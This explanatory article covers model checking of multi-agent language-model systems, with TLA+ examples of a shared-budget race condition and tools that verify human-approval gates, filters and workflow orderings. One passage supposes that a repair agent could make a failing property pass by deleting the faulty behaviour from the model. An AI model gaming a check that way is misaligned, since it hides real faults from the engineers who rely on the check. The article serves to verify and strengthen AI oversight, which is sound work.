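# Model checking agent systems: proving invariants over bounded interleavings or finding counterexamples

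## What invariant checking asks and answers

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a stated property. An engineer writes a specification, a precise description of how the system can move from one situation to the next. A program called a model checker then searches for a behaviour that the specification allows but that breaks the property. The method developed through work on hardware and distributed software, where many components run at once, and researchers now apply it to agent systems. An agent here is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts by calling tools, for instance to edit a file or make a payment. An agent system is one or more agents and the tools, memory, message channels and orchestration code they use. Orchestration code is the ordinary software that decides which agent or tool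 runs next and what it may do.

Agents that work at the same time can fail even when each does its job correctly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live cluster running Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of the services, and the copy would later take a small share of live traffic. A listed the services before the copy existed, so the copy was not on its repair list. B read the service's image before A had repaired it, so it built the copy on the bad image. Both agents reported success. If either had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good image. The failure depends entirely on the order of the steps, and a model checker can search through possible orders.

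### Two agents and one budget

The same kind of failure can occur in four steps. Two purchasing agents, A and B, share a budget of 10, and each wants one item that costs 6. A variable, *spent*, starts at 0. Each agent first checks whether *spent* plus 6 is at most 10 and remembers the result. In its second step, it pays if the check passed, which adds 6 to *spent*, and otherwise does nothing. The property is that *spent* never exceeds 10. Because each agent must check before it pays, the four steps can happen in six possible orders.

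| Order of the four steps | A's check | B's check | Final *spent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checks, A pays, B checks, B pays | passes | fails | 6 |
| B checks, B pays, A checks, A pays | fails | passes | 6 |
| A checks, B checks, A pays, B pays | passes | passes | 12 |
| A checks, B checks, B pays, A pays | passes | passes | 12 |
| B checks, A checks, A pays, B pays | passes | passes | 12 |
| B checks, A checks, B pays, A pays | passes | passes | 12 |

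The two safe orders are the serial ones, in which one agent finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both checks come before either payment. Each check is correct when it runs, but its result is out of date by the time the second agent pays. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes it reappearing when agents call tools.

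The table does not include a language model. A fuller specification would represent the model's decision whether to buy as a free choice, and the checker would try both options.

### States, transitions and invariants

The definitions in Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) still fit today's checkers. A system is a triple $(S, R, s_0)$, where $S$ is a set of states, $R$ is a transition relation that links each state to its possible successors, and $s_0$ is the initial state. A state is the value of every variable in the specification at one moment. In the budget example, the variables are *spent*, how far each agent has got, and the answer each agent remembers. A transition is one indivisible step from one state to the next. A run is a sequence $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ in which $R$ links each state to the one after it, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. An invariant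 is a condition that holds in every reachable state. "*Spent* is at most 10" is not an invariant, because a state with *spent* equal to 12 is reachable.

With several agents, a state usually has several successors, at least one for each agent that can move, because the specification doesn't determine which agent goes next. Each path through $R$ follows one interleaving, which is one possible order of the concurrent agents' steps. A statement about every reachable state therefore covers every interleaving.

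In TLA+, the specification language used in much of the work on agent systems, the triple is written as the formula $Init \land \Box[Next]_{vars}$. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses it to describe the protocols through which agents reach tools and each other. *Init* is true of the permitted initial states, and *Next* is true of the permitted pairs of before and after states. The box means "always", so every step must either satisfy *Next* or leave the variables unchanged.

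The person who writes the specification decides how much happens in one transition, and that choice can change the checker's result. Pnueli's example is the assignment *y := f(y)*. One engineer may treat it as a single step. Another, worried that a second program could act between the reading and writing of *y*, may split it into *t := y* and *y := f(t)* so that the specification includes the interference. In the budget example, merging each agent's check and payment into one transition leaves only two orders, both safe. That is a fair description if the real payment service does both under one lock. If it doesn't, the checker will prove the invariant for a system that differs from the real one.

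A language-model agent's operation splits naturally into three steps. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models them as a read of shared memory, a generation phase in which the language model decides what to do, and a write. Other agents can change the memory during the generation phase, and the write is then based on outdated values.

### Safety and liveness

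Invariants are the simplest kind of safety property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties of concurrent programs into safety and liveness. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a finite run can violate it. In the budget example, four steps are enough. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every agent wanting an item eventually either buys it or learns that it cannot. Only an infinite run can violate a liveness property, because after any finite run the good thing might still happen. In one such infinite run, A keeps acting forever and B never gets a turn. Pnueli rules out that run by requiring fair scheduling, under which no process that is able to move waits forever.

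Many properties can be written as invariants. Pnueli expresses mutual exclusion this way (two programs are never both inside a section of code that only one may occupy), and also freedom from deadlock, where every program waits and none can move. Invariants cannot require progress, so a purchasing system in which no agent ever buys anything still satisfies the budget invariant.

Safety and liveness together do not cover everything that goes wrong in practice. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe metastable failures, in which a burst of load pushes a service into a bad state and the service stays there after the load has eased, often because its clients keep retrying. They found that these failures do not fit neatly into either category, and Amazon's engineers increasingly study them by simulation.

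### The two possible results

A search that runs to completion ends in one of two ways. The first is a counterexample, a concrete sequence of states from an initial state to one that violates the property. For the budget it could read:

1. *Spent* is 0 and neither agent has moved.
2. A's check has passed.
3. B's check has passed too.
4. A has paid, and *spent* is 6.
5. B has paid, and *spent* is 12.

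An engineer can follow the counterexample line by line and see which step ran too early. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) explains that TLC, a widely used checker for TLA+, produces a trace of the shortest possible length when it runs on a single thread. The engineer therefore doesn't have to pick the relevant steps out of a long log.

The other result is a bounded proof that no behaviour within the stated bounds violates the property. A bound is a limit on the search, such as the number of agents or the length of a message queue. Yu and his co-authors give the example of a specification that allows any number of processors and message queues of any length. To check it, the engineer might fix the number of processors at three and cap each queue at three messages. TLC then examines every state reachable within those limits.

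The result holds only for that instance. If the price in the budget example is 5 instead of 6, all six orders are safe, since two purchases come to exactly 10. A checker would report a bounded proof for two agents. With a third agent, all three can check before anyone pays, which takes *spent* to 15.

Small instances can still expose errors. Khan formalised four ways in which agents that share memory and tools can go wrong, and TLC found a counterexample for each with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. But exhaustive search quickly becomes more demanding as instances grow. For a system that coordinates agents' access to shared text, *S-Bus* (2026) reports an exhaustive TLC run over 20,763,484 states with three agents; the reported run with four agents used a reduced model. If a search runs out of time or memory before it finds a violation or covers the instance,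 it doesn't establish whether the invariant holds for that instance.

### Why a few test runs are not enough

If $n$ agents take $k$ steps each, the number of interleavings is

$$\frac{(nk)!}{(k!)^n}.$$

If $n$ agents each take $k$ steps, there are $(nk)!$ ways to order all the steps. Each agent's own steps must stay in their given order, so we divide by $k!$ once for each agent, which leaves $(nk)!/(k!)^n$ interleavings. Two agents of two steps have 6 interleavings, three agents of five steps have 756,756, and three agents of ten steps have about 5.6 trillion. Musuvathi and Qadeer's *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* gives this formula as the worst case for the number of executions of a program. Locks and waiting rule out some orders, but every free choice by a language model multiplies the number that remain.

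A test run samples one of these orders, and some orders are more likely than others. Suppose the two purchasing agents each start at a random moment within the same hour, and each pays 10 milliseconds after checking. They overspend only if they start within 10 milliseconds of each other, which happens about once in 180,000 runs. If the delay between checking and paying is one minute instead, they overspend in about one run in 30. Even then, there is roughly an even chance that 20 test runs will include no overspending.

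Language-model agents are closer to the one-minute case. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a model's reasoning takes seconds to minutes while a tool call takes milliseconds, so other agents have far more time to change what the first agent has read. Some ordering faults in agent systems are therefore common enough to notice without a model checker. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on ten workloads chosen for contention, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials.

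The case for exhaustive search is that some failures need a longer, more specific sequence of steps. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TraceFix* that a coordination protocol can succeed in every observed run and still stall when steps occur in an order nobody has tried. Musuvathi and Qadeer point out that even after days of stress testing, the share of orders covered is unknown and probably very low.

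The best-documented examples come from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a fault in the database DynamoDB that could have lost customers' data. The fault had passed design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing with injected faults before TLC found it. The shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps. Another AWS algorithm had a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. TLC also found that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed still failed through a different sequence of steps. These are a company's accounts of its own successes, with no count of the specifications that revealed no bugs, but the individual cases are specific enough to be useful evidence.

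### Where the method comes from

The ideas are much older than language models. In 1977, Pnueli brought temporal logic, whose formulas describe what holds always or eventually along a run, to the study of programs. He argued that earlier theories of correctness dealt with programs that start, compute and stop, and offered little for operating systems, which are supposed to keep running and answering requests. TLC, a model checker for Lamport's language TLA+, followed in 1999 at Compaq, where engineers used it to find errors in the protocol that keeps a multiprocessor's memory caches consistent. That first version checked invariants and deadlock but not liveness. By the time of the 2015 article, Amazon's engineers had applied TLA+ to ten large systems. Other checkers were built specifically for multi-agent systems. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio and Raimondi, 2006) presented one that handles properties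 about what agents know and what groups of them can bring about, and *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a later version. Its agents are finite state machines with an explicit list of permitted actions in each state, so they are far more constrained than a language model that can choose its actions freely. The approach has still carried over to language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of that work, identifies temporal logic as the dominant specification language and model checking as the most common underlying algorithm.

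## Writing an agent system as an executable specification

To check the two purchasing agents, an engineer first has to write them as a state machine. Its variables should be the facts that can affect whether the property holds. The budget example includes its three variables because each can affect whether *spent* passes 10. It leaves out the wording of the prompts and the choice of goods, which can't. Omitting a fact that matters is a more serious mistake than including one that doesn't, and it is easy to overlook facts that belong to no agent, such as a payment request that an agent has sent but the payment service hasn't yet received.

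The engineer then describes one or more initial states. If some of the budget might already be gone when the agents start, *spent* can begin at any value from 0 to 10, and the checker starts from each value.

Specifications usually express the moves from one state to another as guarded actions. The guard is a condition that must hold before the action can happen, and the effect gives the values of the variables afterwards. For a payment, the guard is that the agent has checked and not yet paid, and the effect is that *spent* rises by 6 if the check passed. When the guards of several actions hold at once, the state has several successors.

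### The shared budget in TLA+

The whole example fits in one short module:

```
---- MODULE Budget ----
EXTENDS Integers
CONSTANTS Agents, Price, Limit
VARIABLES spent, pc, ok
vars == <<spent, pc, ok>>

Init == /\ spent = 0
        /\ pc = [a \in Agents |-> "check"]
        /\ ok = [a \in Agents |-> FALSE]

Check(a) == /\ pc[a] = "check"
            /\ ok' = [ok EXCEPT ![a] = (spent + Price <= Limit)]
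            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "pay"]
            /\ UNCHANGED spent

Pay(a) == /\ pc[a] = "pay"
          /\ spent' = IF ok[a] THEN spent + Price ELSE spent
          /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "done"]
          /\ UNCHANGED ok

Next == \E a \in Agents : Check(a) \/ Pay(a)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
WithinBudget == spent <= Limit
====
```

The first line names the module, and `EXTENDS Integers` provides whole-number arithmetic. `CONSTANTS` lists values that stay fixed during a run. The engineer sets them when starting the checker (here two agents, a price of 6 and a limit of 10), so the same text also works for three agents or a price of 5. `VARIABLES` lists what can change: the amount spent, each agent's position `pc` (short for "program counter") and each agent's remembered answer `ok`. The symbol `==` defines a name, and the next line uses it to make `vars` stand for all three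 variables.

`Init` describes the starting state, in which nothing is spent, every agent is about to check, and no agent has recorded a passed check. The symbol `/\` means "and". The expression `[a \in Agents |-> "check"]` is a table with one entry per agent, each holding the value "check".

`Check(a)` is the first step of agent `a`, and its first line is the guard. A prime marks the value after the step, so the second line sets the agent's new answer to true or false depending on whether another purchase fits within the limit. `EXCEPT` leaves the other agents' entries unchanged. The third line moves the agent on to "pay". The last line is needed to keep `spent` the same, because a TLA+ action is a logical formula, and a formula that doesn't mention `spent'` would allow it to take any value.

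`Pay(a)` has the same structure. It adds the price to `spent` if the agent has recorded a passed check, moves the agent to "done" and leaves `ok` unchanged. The bug is that it doesn't compare `spent` with the limit again.

In `Next`, `\E a \in Agents` means "for some agent" and `\/` means "or", so one agent takes one of its two steps. All the interleavings arise because the line doesn't specify which agent. `Spec` combines the starting condition with the steps, and `[]` is how the box is typed. The engineer gives the checker the name of the invariant, `WithinBudget`. The row of equals signs closes the module.

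With two agents there are 13 reachable states, and in one of them `spent` is 12. At a price of 5 the invariant holds, but TLC by default still reports a deadlock, because no guard holds once both agents are done. That is the intended ending, so the engineer switches off the deadlock check or adds a step that the finished system can take.

### What makes the text executable

A specification is executable when a program can compute, from any state, the states that may come next. Some valid TLA+ formulas don't meet this condition. For example, an action that raises `spent` by an arbitrary natural number has infinitely many successor states, so TLC can't list them. The engineer has to replace the natural numbers with a finite range.

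Once a program can compute successor states from a specification, the specification has several uses. A simulator repeatedly picks a random successor and prints the resulting run. An engineer can explore by hand, choosing each step from a list of possible ones. A model checker follows every possible step. Engineers can also turn a run into a test that forces the real agents to take their steps in the same order.

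A prose requirement can be ambiguous. "The agents must not overspend" leaves open whether money counts as spent when an agent sends the payment or when the service confirms it, so two engineers can agree on the sentence and build different systems. Published formulas can also differ from their prose descriptions. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) presents a library of 23 formulas for agent safety, one of which forbids any email after a deletion. The matching test scenario describes the violation as a deletion followed by an email without human approval in between. The formula has no term for approval, so it would also reject a run in which a person had approved. Evaluating the formula on two short runs, one with approval and one without, is enough to reveal the mismatch.

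Program code is precise and executable, but each run follows one order of steps and one set of model answers. The program's state also includes network connections, prompt text and the internals of libraries, so an engineer can't easily stop it at any point and list everything that might happen next. A specification keeps only the few variables that matter and can leave a decision open, as `Next` does.

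### How much happens in one step

Merging an agent's check and payment into one step hides the overspend in the budget example. A practical rule is to end a step wherever another component could act and change something relevant. In PlusCal, which reads more like ordinary programming than TLA+ and translates into it, engineers mark steps with labels. Everything between one label and the next happens as a single transition.

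A common mistake is to specify a tool call as a single step. A payment call looks like one action in the orchestration code, but the request, the transfer of money and the reply happen at different times. If the connection fails after the transfer but before the reply, the agent gets an error and may pay again. A single-step specification has no state in which the money has moved but the agent hasn't received the reply.

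If the engineer splits a step too finely, the model still includes every original order, because an agent can take its smaller steps in a row. However, the search takes longer, and the checker may report an interference that a real lock prevents. Merging too many steps into one can hide a real violation.

The same trade-off applies to how finely the states distinguish situations. Fang sorts states by category (such as memory or tool use), by operation (such as read or write) and by the specific tool or memory address, which gives about 120 states for the test agent. Fang chose this level of detail by trying several on five separate scenarios, and mapping real events to states still needs human judgement. Such tuning can show that the states suffice for the violations in those scenarios, but not that two components never interfere within what the specification treats as one state.

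### Combining several machines

In the budget module, both agents share one definition. In a larger system, an engineer writes a separate machine for each agent, tool or policy and then combines them. A combined state is a tuple with one state from each machine. For two machines with states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and transition relations $R_1$ and $R_2$, the simplest combination is interleaving:

$$(s_1, s_2) \to (s_1', s_2) \text{ if } R_1(s_1, s_1'), \qquad (s_1, s_2) \to (s_1, s_2') \text{ if } R_2(s_2, s_2').$$

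One machine moves and the other waits. The alternative is a shared step, in which both machines move at once on the same event:

$$(s_1, s_2) \xrightarrow{e} (s_1', s_2') \text{ if } s_1 \xrightarrow{e} s_1' \text{ and } s_2 \xrightarrow{e} s_2'.$$

Interleaving suits agents that run independently, but components that must register the same event, such as a tool and the policy that permits its use, are better modeled with shared steps.

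A framework from Cisco, described in *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), uses both. It gives each agent a kernel, a piece of control software that decides when the agent may act on the outside world. The kernel combines separate finite Mealy machines for tool use, model calls, lifecycle, policy and tracing. A Mealy machine attaches its output to a transition rather than to a state, as a Moore machine does. Augé and colleagues chose Mealy machines because a decision to allow, deny or defer belongs to a particular event. The kernel keeps one ordered queue and sends one event at a time to all its machines. Machines with a transition for that event take it, and the others stay in their current states.

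In the paper's example, a travel planner's itinerary agent needs a person's approval before it queries a route database. When the model proposes the query, the tool machine starts validating the call. The policy requires approval, so the lifecycle control moves to "paused". If the operator refuses, the kernel stores the refusal for the next model call and resumes, and the tool call closes without reaching the database. The system can perform network traffic and other outside work only at designated transitions after authorisation, so a late reply must enter the queue as a new event and can't overwrite the state directly.

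MAS-Lab has no common queue between agents. Each kernel advances on its own and affects the others through messages. Augé and colleagues conclude that an agent system can't be modelled as a single global state machine. This is a fair description of how the software runs, since no controller holds the whole state, but a model checker can treat the tuple of all the kernels' states and the contents of every message channel as a global state. That state has finitely many values if the engineer caps the channels and the data. Augé and colleagues use their machines to run, record and replay agents and don't report searching these global states.

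Its size would be the main obstacle. Machines with $|S_1|, \ldots, |S_n|$ states have up to $|S_1| \times \cdots \times |S_n|$ combined states. If each of five machines in a kernel had five states, one agent would have up to 3,125 combinations, two agents about 9.8 million and three about 30.5 billion, not counting messages. The number of reachable combinations can be much smaller. In the budget example, only 13 of the 108 combinations of variable values are reachable. Shared steps also rule out many combinations, because machines that share an event must take it together.

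Augé and colleagues argue that the combination makes testing easier, because adding a machine never alters the transitions of an existing one. They added four controls to the travel planner: event recording, a budget cap, a content filter and a circuit breaker that halts after repeated tool failures. They reused stored model answers so that randomness couldn't cause differences between runs. On six ordinary queries, no control intervened and the runs were identical to those of the uncontrolled system. On a query with a forbidden destination, the filter blocked the itinerary agent's database call and left the other three agents' steps unchanged.

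They infer from this that engineers can test each control alone and need no combined tests. That inference is too strong, because a new machine can change which events reach the other machines even though it leaves their rules alone. If a circuit breaker counted a blocked call as a failure, a correctly working filter could trip a correctly working breaker and halt the agent. Some properties fail only when the controls are combined, and six queries that found no violation are weak evidence about those properties.

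A developer can also write one global workflow and have a tool generate each agent's program from it, as in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026). In the paper's example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor. The reviewer and executor then send their results to an orchestrator, which should read the review first. If the orchestrator takes whichever message arrives first, a fast executor can leave the run unable to finish as the workflow requires. The generated programs avoid this by having the planner tell the orchestrator whether a review is coming, so that the orchestrator waits for it if so. Machine-checked proofs in Lean show that the generated programs never deadlock. The proofs cover the message-passing but not the quality of the plan or the review.

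### The language model as a free choice

Model calls in Bollig and colleagues' workflows are opaque: the developer states what type of value comes back and nothing about how the model arrives at it. Specifications for model checking treat the language model in much the same way. The budget module needs one more action:

```
Decide(a) == /\ pc[a] = "decide"
             /\ \E buy \in BOOLEAN :
                  pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = IF buy THEN "check" ELSE "done"]
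             /\ UNCHANGED <<spent, ok>>
```

Agents now start at "decide", and `Next` gains `Decide(a)` as a third alternative. The second line lets `buy` be either true or false, and the checker explores both. This raises the number of reachable states from 13 to 27. PlusCal provides `either`/`or` for the same purpose, and Xia and colleagues use such branches in TraceFix so that the checker can explore agents' decisions.

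Fang calls the model a non-deterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine that the orchestration layer defines. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) extends this idea with a formal model in which a single sequence $\omega$ holds all outside answers, and a run takes the next element whenever it needs one. The sequence supplies the model's outputs, random numbers, people's decisions, clock times and even the order in which agents get their turns. Once $\omega$ is fixed, the run is deterministic, so checking every interleaving and every model answer means checking every $\omega$.

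A language model can write countless texts, so the engineer groups the possible outcomes by what the orchestration code will do with them. For a purchasing agent, the groups might be a valid order, a refusal, and the easily forgotten cases of text that the code can't parse and no answer before the timeout.

The value of the free choice rests on a simple inclusion. If every run of the real system corresponds to some run of the specification,

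$$\text{Runs}(\text{system}) \subseteq \text{Runs}(\text{specification}),$$

then a safety property that holds in all runs of the specification also holds in the real system. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the model's reasoning or training. The price is that some counterexamples may never occur in practice. The checker will report that both agents bought the item even if, for reasons the specification leaves out, the two models never want it at the same time. An engineer can remove such a counterexample by narrowing the choices, but then the proof depends on the models continuing to behave that way.

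If the specification omits a choice that a real agent has, the inclusion fails and a proof can be wrong. In the module above, an agent can pay only after checking and only once. Suppose this rule appears only in the prompt, and the payment tool accepts any call at any time. A single agent could then pay twice and spend 12, but the checker would never explore that run. A guard should therefore represent a restriction that code enforces, not just an instruction in a prompt.

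Such instructions can be unreliable. In *HEXIS*, WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026) gave agents written procedures and measured how often they met every requirement that a program could check, such as the output format and the use of required tools. On a set of mathematical problems, the share of fully compliant runs ranged from 23.1% to 79.3% across four models. A specification that turned those requirements into guards would have excluded many of the actual runs.

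A free choice also has no probabilities attached. The checker returns the same counterexample whether the purchasing agents pay 10 milliseconds or one minute after checking, although the longer delay makes overspending far more common. Developers therefore have to estimate separately how urgent the fix is.

Fang's evaluation ran the agent first and then analysed the recorded run, in which the model had already made all its choices, so it doesn't test how well the oracle approach covers possible behaviour. It used an agent built on GPT-4-turbo with 15 tools, and 15 scenarios of 8 to 42 steps, each with a safe counterpart. The analyser scored 86.67% at detecting violations. Simple conditions before and after each action scored 80%, a difference of one scenario in 15, which was not statistically significant. A variant that checked four components separately and combined the results scored 26.67%.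 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* places the work in its group at high risk of bias. Khan judges AgentVerify's composed machines better suited to complex orchestration than his own method, which classifies captured records of operations, but the 15 scenarios don't test this.

### Where specifications come from

People still write many specifications. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) presents two general models. One describes a host agent that talks to the user, divides up the task and hands the parts to other agents and tools. The other describes how each part progresses from creation to completion. The paper also defines 17 properties for the first model and 14 for the second, so a team could adapt both models instead of writing new ones.

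Estimates of how long it takes to write a specification vary widely. *EPTCS 399*, a workshop volume on modelling real systems, reports that building a detailed and accurate model often takes months or years before any analysis begins. Amazon's two-week example covered a single algorithm. Much of the effort goes into deciding what to leave out of the model.

HEXIS starts from an agent skill, a document of instructions and background knowledge that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Many teams already have such documents. A language model turns the document into a state machine whose states contain model calls, tool calls or judgements, and whose transitions have explicit conditions. The runtime then follows this machine, which serves as both the specification and the orchestration code, so the agent no longer works out from the document what to do next.

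Before accepting a machine, the compiler checks it for structural errors and for violations of the rules it extracted from the document. To check that a required operation always precedes a successful ending, it deletes every state that performs the operation and tests whether a successful ending is still reachable. This small exhaustive search ignores the conditions on transitions, so it covers every possible path and some impossible ones. The compiler then revises the machine using recorded runs and keeps a revision only if the new machine still reproduces every run it had already accepted.

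WorldBuilder013 and Li print one complete machine, with 12 states and 19 transitions, for mathematical questions with lettered options. It writes the chosen letter to a file, reads the file back and has a model compare the two. Deleting the comparison state makes the "verified" ending unreachable, but that ending only certifies that the file holds the chosen letter, not that the letter is right. Tracing the transitions by hand also shows that the second repair uses a model call but never changes the file. After a failed comparison, the machine returns to the writing state if its repair counter is below 2. On the second failure the counter reaches 2, the model composes a new write command, and the next rule sends the run to an "unverified" report before the command can execute. This slip is harmless here and breaks none of the rules, but a reader can find such slips in a state machine and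 would struggle to find them in a prompt.

The evaluation compared HEXIS with the same agent given the skill as plain text, using four models and four benchmarks of 51 to 121 test tasks each. HEXIS did better in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations and tied in the other, with an average gain of 16.2 percentage points. The gains were 31.4 to 38.0 points on the mathematical problems and 1.9 to 4.0 points on a data-analysis benchmark, where they amount to one or two tasks out of 51.

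| Benchmark | Skill as text | Machine as text | Machine run by HEXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 45.6% | 63.2% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 44.6% | 33.9% | 76.9% |
| Data analysis | 78.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Long documents | 7.8% | 11.8% | 21.6% |

The table gives success rates for one of the models, qwen3.6-flash. In the middle column, the model received the finished machine as written instructions and had to track its own progress. On average, success was 16.8 points lower and compliance 28.0 points lower than when software ran the machine. Most of the benefit therefore came from software enforcing the machine, and a clearer description alone was an unreliable substitute.

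These results concern single agents on ordinary tasks and don't involve searching for bad interleavings. WorldBuilder013 and Li also point out that a branch may be missing if neither the document nor the recorded runs contain it, and that recorded runs never rule out a machine that permits too much. Permitting too much is tolerable in a specification used only for checking, where it leads to counterexamples that can't happen, but in a machine that drives an agent, it lets the agent do what the instructions forbid.

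*SpecMAS* (Agrawal, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents for the whole process. From a standard operating procedure, which describes how a system should work, the agents identify the system's modes, variables and transitions and write a model for NuSMV, an established model checker. A separate agent extracts the properties, both stated and implied, from the procedure. When a property fails, a debugging agent uses the counterexample to correct the model, and this repeats until every property holds. The paper demonstrates SpecMAS on case studies and proposes a benchmark dataset for comparing such tools.

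They describe the outcome as provably correct by construction, but the proof only relates one generated text to another. Suppose the procedure allows two clerks to approve the same refund. The checker finds the double approval, and the debugging agent can make the property pass by deleting that behaviour from the model. The procedure still has the fault, but the model no longer shows it. *PAT Agent Autoformalization for Model Checking* describes a similar repair loop in which the user specifies the properties. This gives the check an independent standard, although the repair can still remove real behaviour from the model.

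The number to look for is therefore how often generated specifications keep their intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports it for translations into PDDL, a planning language whose actions have conditions and effects, much like guarded actions. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were correct in meaning, although far more were valid in form. Newer models may do better, and results for TLA+ may differ. But a translation that parses and runs can still describe the wrong system, so the benchmark in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+* also compares generated specifications with recorded runs of the code.

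## Matching each property to a checker

Once the specification exists, the engineer must state each requirement precisely and choose a program that can check it. The engineer can sort requirements by the evidence needed to show that the system broke them. For the budget, a single snapshot with *spent* at 12 is enough. For "a person approves before an agent pays", the evidence is the log up to the payment. For "every agent eventually gets an answer", a liveness property, no finite log is enough. Other requirements concern a single request or one function in the code, and some cover any number of agents.

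| Kind of requirement | Agent example | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on single states | *Spent* never exceeds 10 | TLC or Apalache |
| Order of events | No payment happens before an approval | An automaton combined with the workflow graph |
| Something eventually happens | Every agent that asks for an item eventually buys it or receives a refusal | A checker that handles fairness, such as TLC or NuSMV |
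| Rule about one request | The payment tool rejects any single request above 10 | A logical solver, such as Z3 |
| Property of program code | The function that parses the bank's reply never reads past the end of the reply | A code checker, such as CBMC for the language C |
| Claim for any number of agents | However many agents share the budget, they never overspend | A theorem prover, such as Lean |

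Apalache reads TLA+ too, but it hands the question to a logical solver instead of listing states one by one as TLC does.

The rows overlap. An engineer can turn the approval rule into an invariant by adding two variables to the specification: *approved*, which records whether an approval has happened, and *breach*, which becomes true if an agent pays while *approved* is false. TLC can then check the invariant that *breach* stays false. This works for every ordering rule that needs only finite memory. Automata have their own row because many agent workflows already exist as graphs, so nobody has to write a specification first.

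Choosing the wrong row can give a correct proof of a property that is too weak. For example, a solver can prove that the payment tool rejects every request above 10, but two agents that each request 6 will still overspend.

### Three requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Three are enough for most agent requirements. $\mathbf{G}$ means "now and at every later moment", which TLA+ writes as `[]`. $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment", which TLA+ writes as `<>`. $\mathbf{O}$, for "once", means "now or at some earlier moment".

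$$\mathbf{G}\,(spent \le 10)$$

Read aloud: "At every moment, *spent* is at most 10."

$$\mathbf{G}\,(pay \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\;approve)$$

"Whenever a payment happens, an approval has already happened."

$$\mathbf{G}\,(ask \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,(bought \lor refused))$$

"Whenever an agent asks for an item, it sooner or later buys the item or receives a refusal."

Reading a formula aloud is a cheap way to find mistakes. The approval formula lets one approval cover every later payment, which is probably not what the finance department meant. If each payment needs a fresh approval, the formula becomes

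$$\mathbf{G}\,(pay \rightarrow \mathbf{Y}\,(\neg pay \;\mathbf{S}\; approve)),$$

where $\mathbf{Y}$ means "at the previous moment" and $\mathbf{S}$ means "since". It reads: "Whenever a payment happens, there has been an approval, and no other payment since."

The "eventually" requirement needs a fairness assumption. In the budget module, the natural liveness property is that both agents finish, `<>(\A a \in Agents : pc[a] = "done")`. TLC will reject it because `Spec` allows steps that change nothing, so a run in which nothing ever happens is legal. The engineer adds `WF_vars(Next)`, which requires that if some step of `Next` stays possible, one eventually happens. Each agent has only two steps, so both must then finish. If one agent could poll forever, its polling alone would satisfy this condition, and the engineer would need a separate fairness condition for each agent.

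Putting a fairness condition on the `Decide` action means assuming that every call to the language model returns in the real system. If calls can hang, the orchestration code needs a timeout, and the specification should put the fairness condition on the timeout instead.

### Ordering rules on a workflow graph

Developers who use an agent framework often lay out the workflow as a graph of steps, which a program can read directly. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for four frameworks. LangGraph code lists nodes and edges explicitly. For CrewAI, the tool works out the graph from a list of tasks and a setting that makes them run in sequence or under a manager. For AutoGen's group chats, it uses the order of speakers. For Google's ADK, it flattens a tree of nested sequential, parallel and looping agents. For all four, the resulting graph has one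 entry, some exits and a label on each node, such as model call, tool, router or human step.

The tool then runs six structural checks. They test whether:

- the entry leads to every exit;
- every reachable node leads to some exit;
- only exits lack outgoing edges;
- every edge out of a router is conditional;
- every tool node names its tools;
- the graph contains a human step at all.

A stricter, optional check works like the deletion test in HEXIS. It removes all human steps and searches from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool avoids human approval. When a check fails, the checker usually prints a path that shows the fault. For an email assistant with a missing edge, the path runs from the start through classification, routing and the normal-priority handler to a drafting step with no outgoing edge.

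The tool offers seven forms of ordering rule. A rule can forbid an event, require one event to follow another, require a response within $k$ steps, require a chain of responses, or require one condition to hold until another event occurs. The other two forms join rules with "and" or "or". The tool compiles each rule into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and has exactly one next state for each. For example, a ban on deleting a database table needs two states, "fine" and "violated".

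Suppose a purchasing workflow goes from classification to approval to payment, with a shortcut from classification to payment for small orders. An automaton for "no payment before an approval" has the states "not approved", "approved" and "violated". The checker searches over pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state. It starts at the entry with "not approved", feeds each node's event to the automaton and follows every edge. The search reaches payment through the approval step with the automaton in "approved". It also reaches payment through the shortcut with the automaton still in "not approved", and the payment event then moves the automaton to "violated". Tracing back the pairs gives the offending path. The search stops at any pair it has already visited, so it terminates even when the workflow has loops, and it covers at most $|V| \times |Q|$ pairs for $|V|$ nodes and $|Q|$ automaton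 states.

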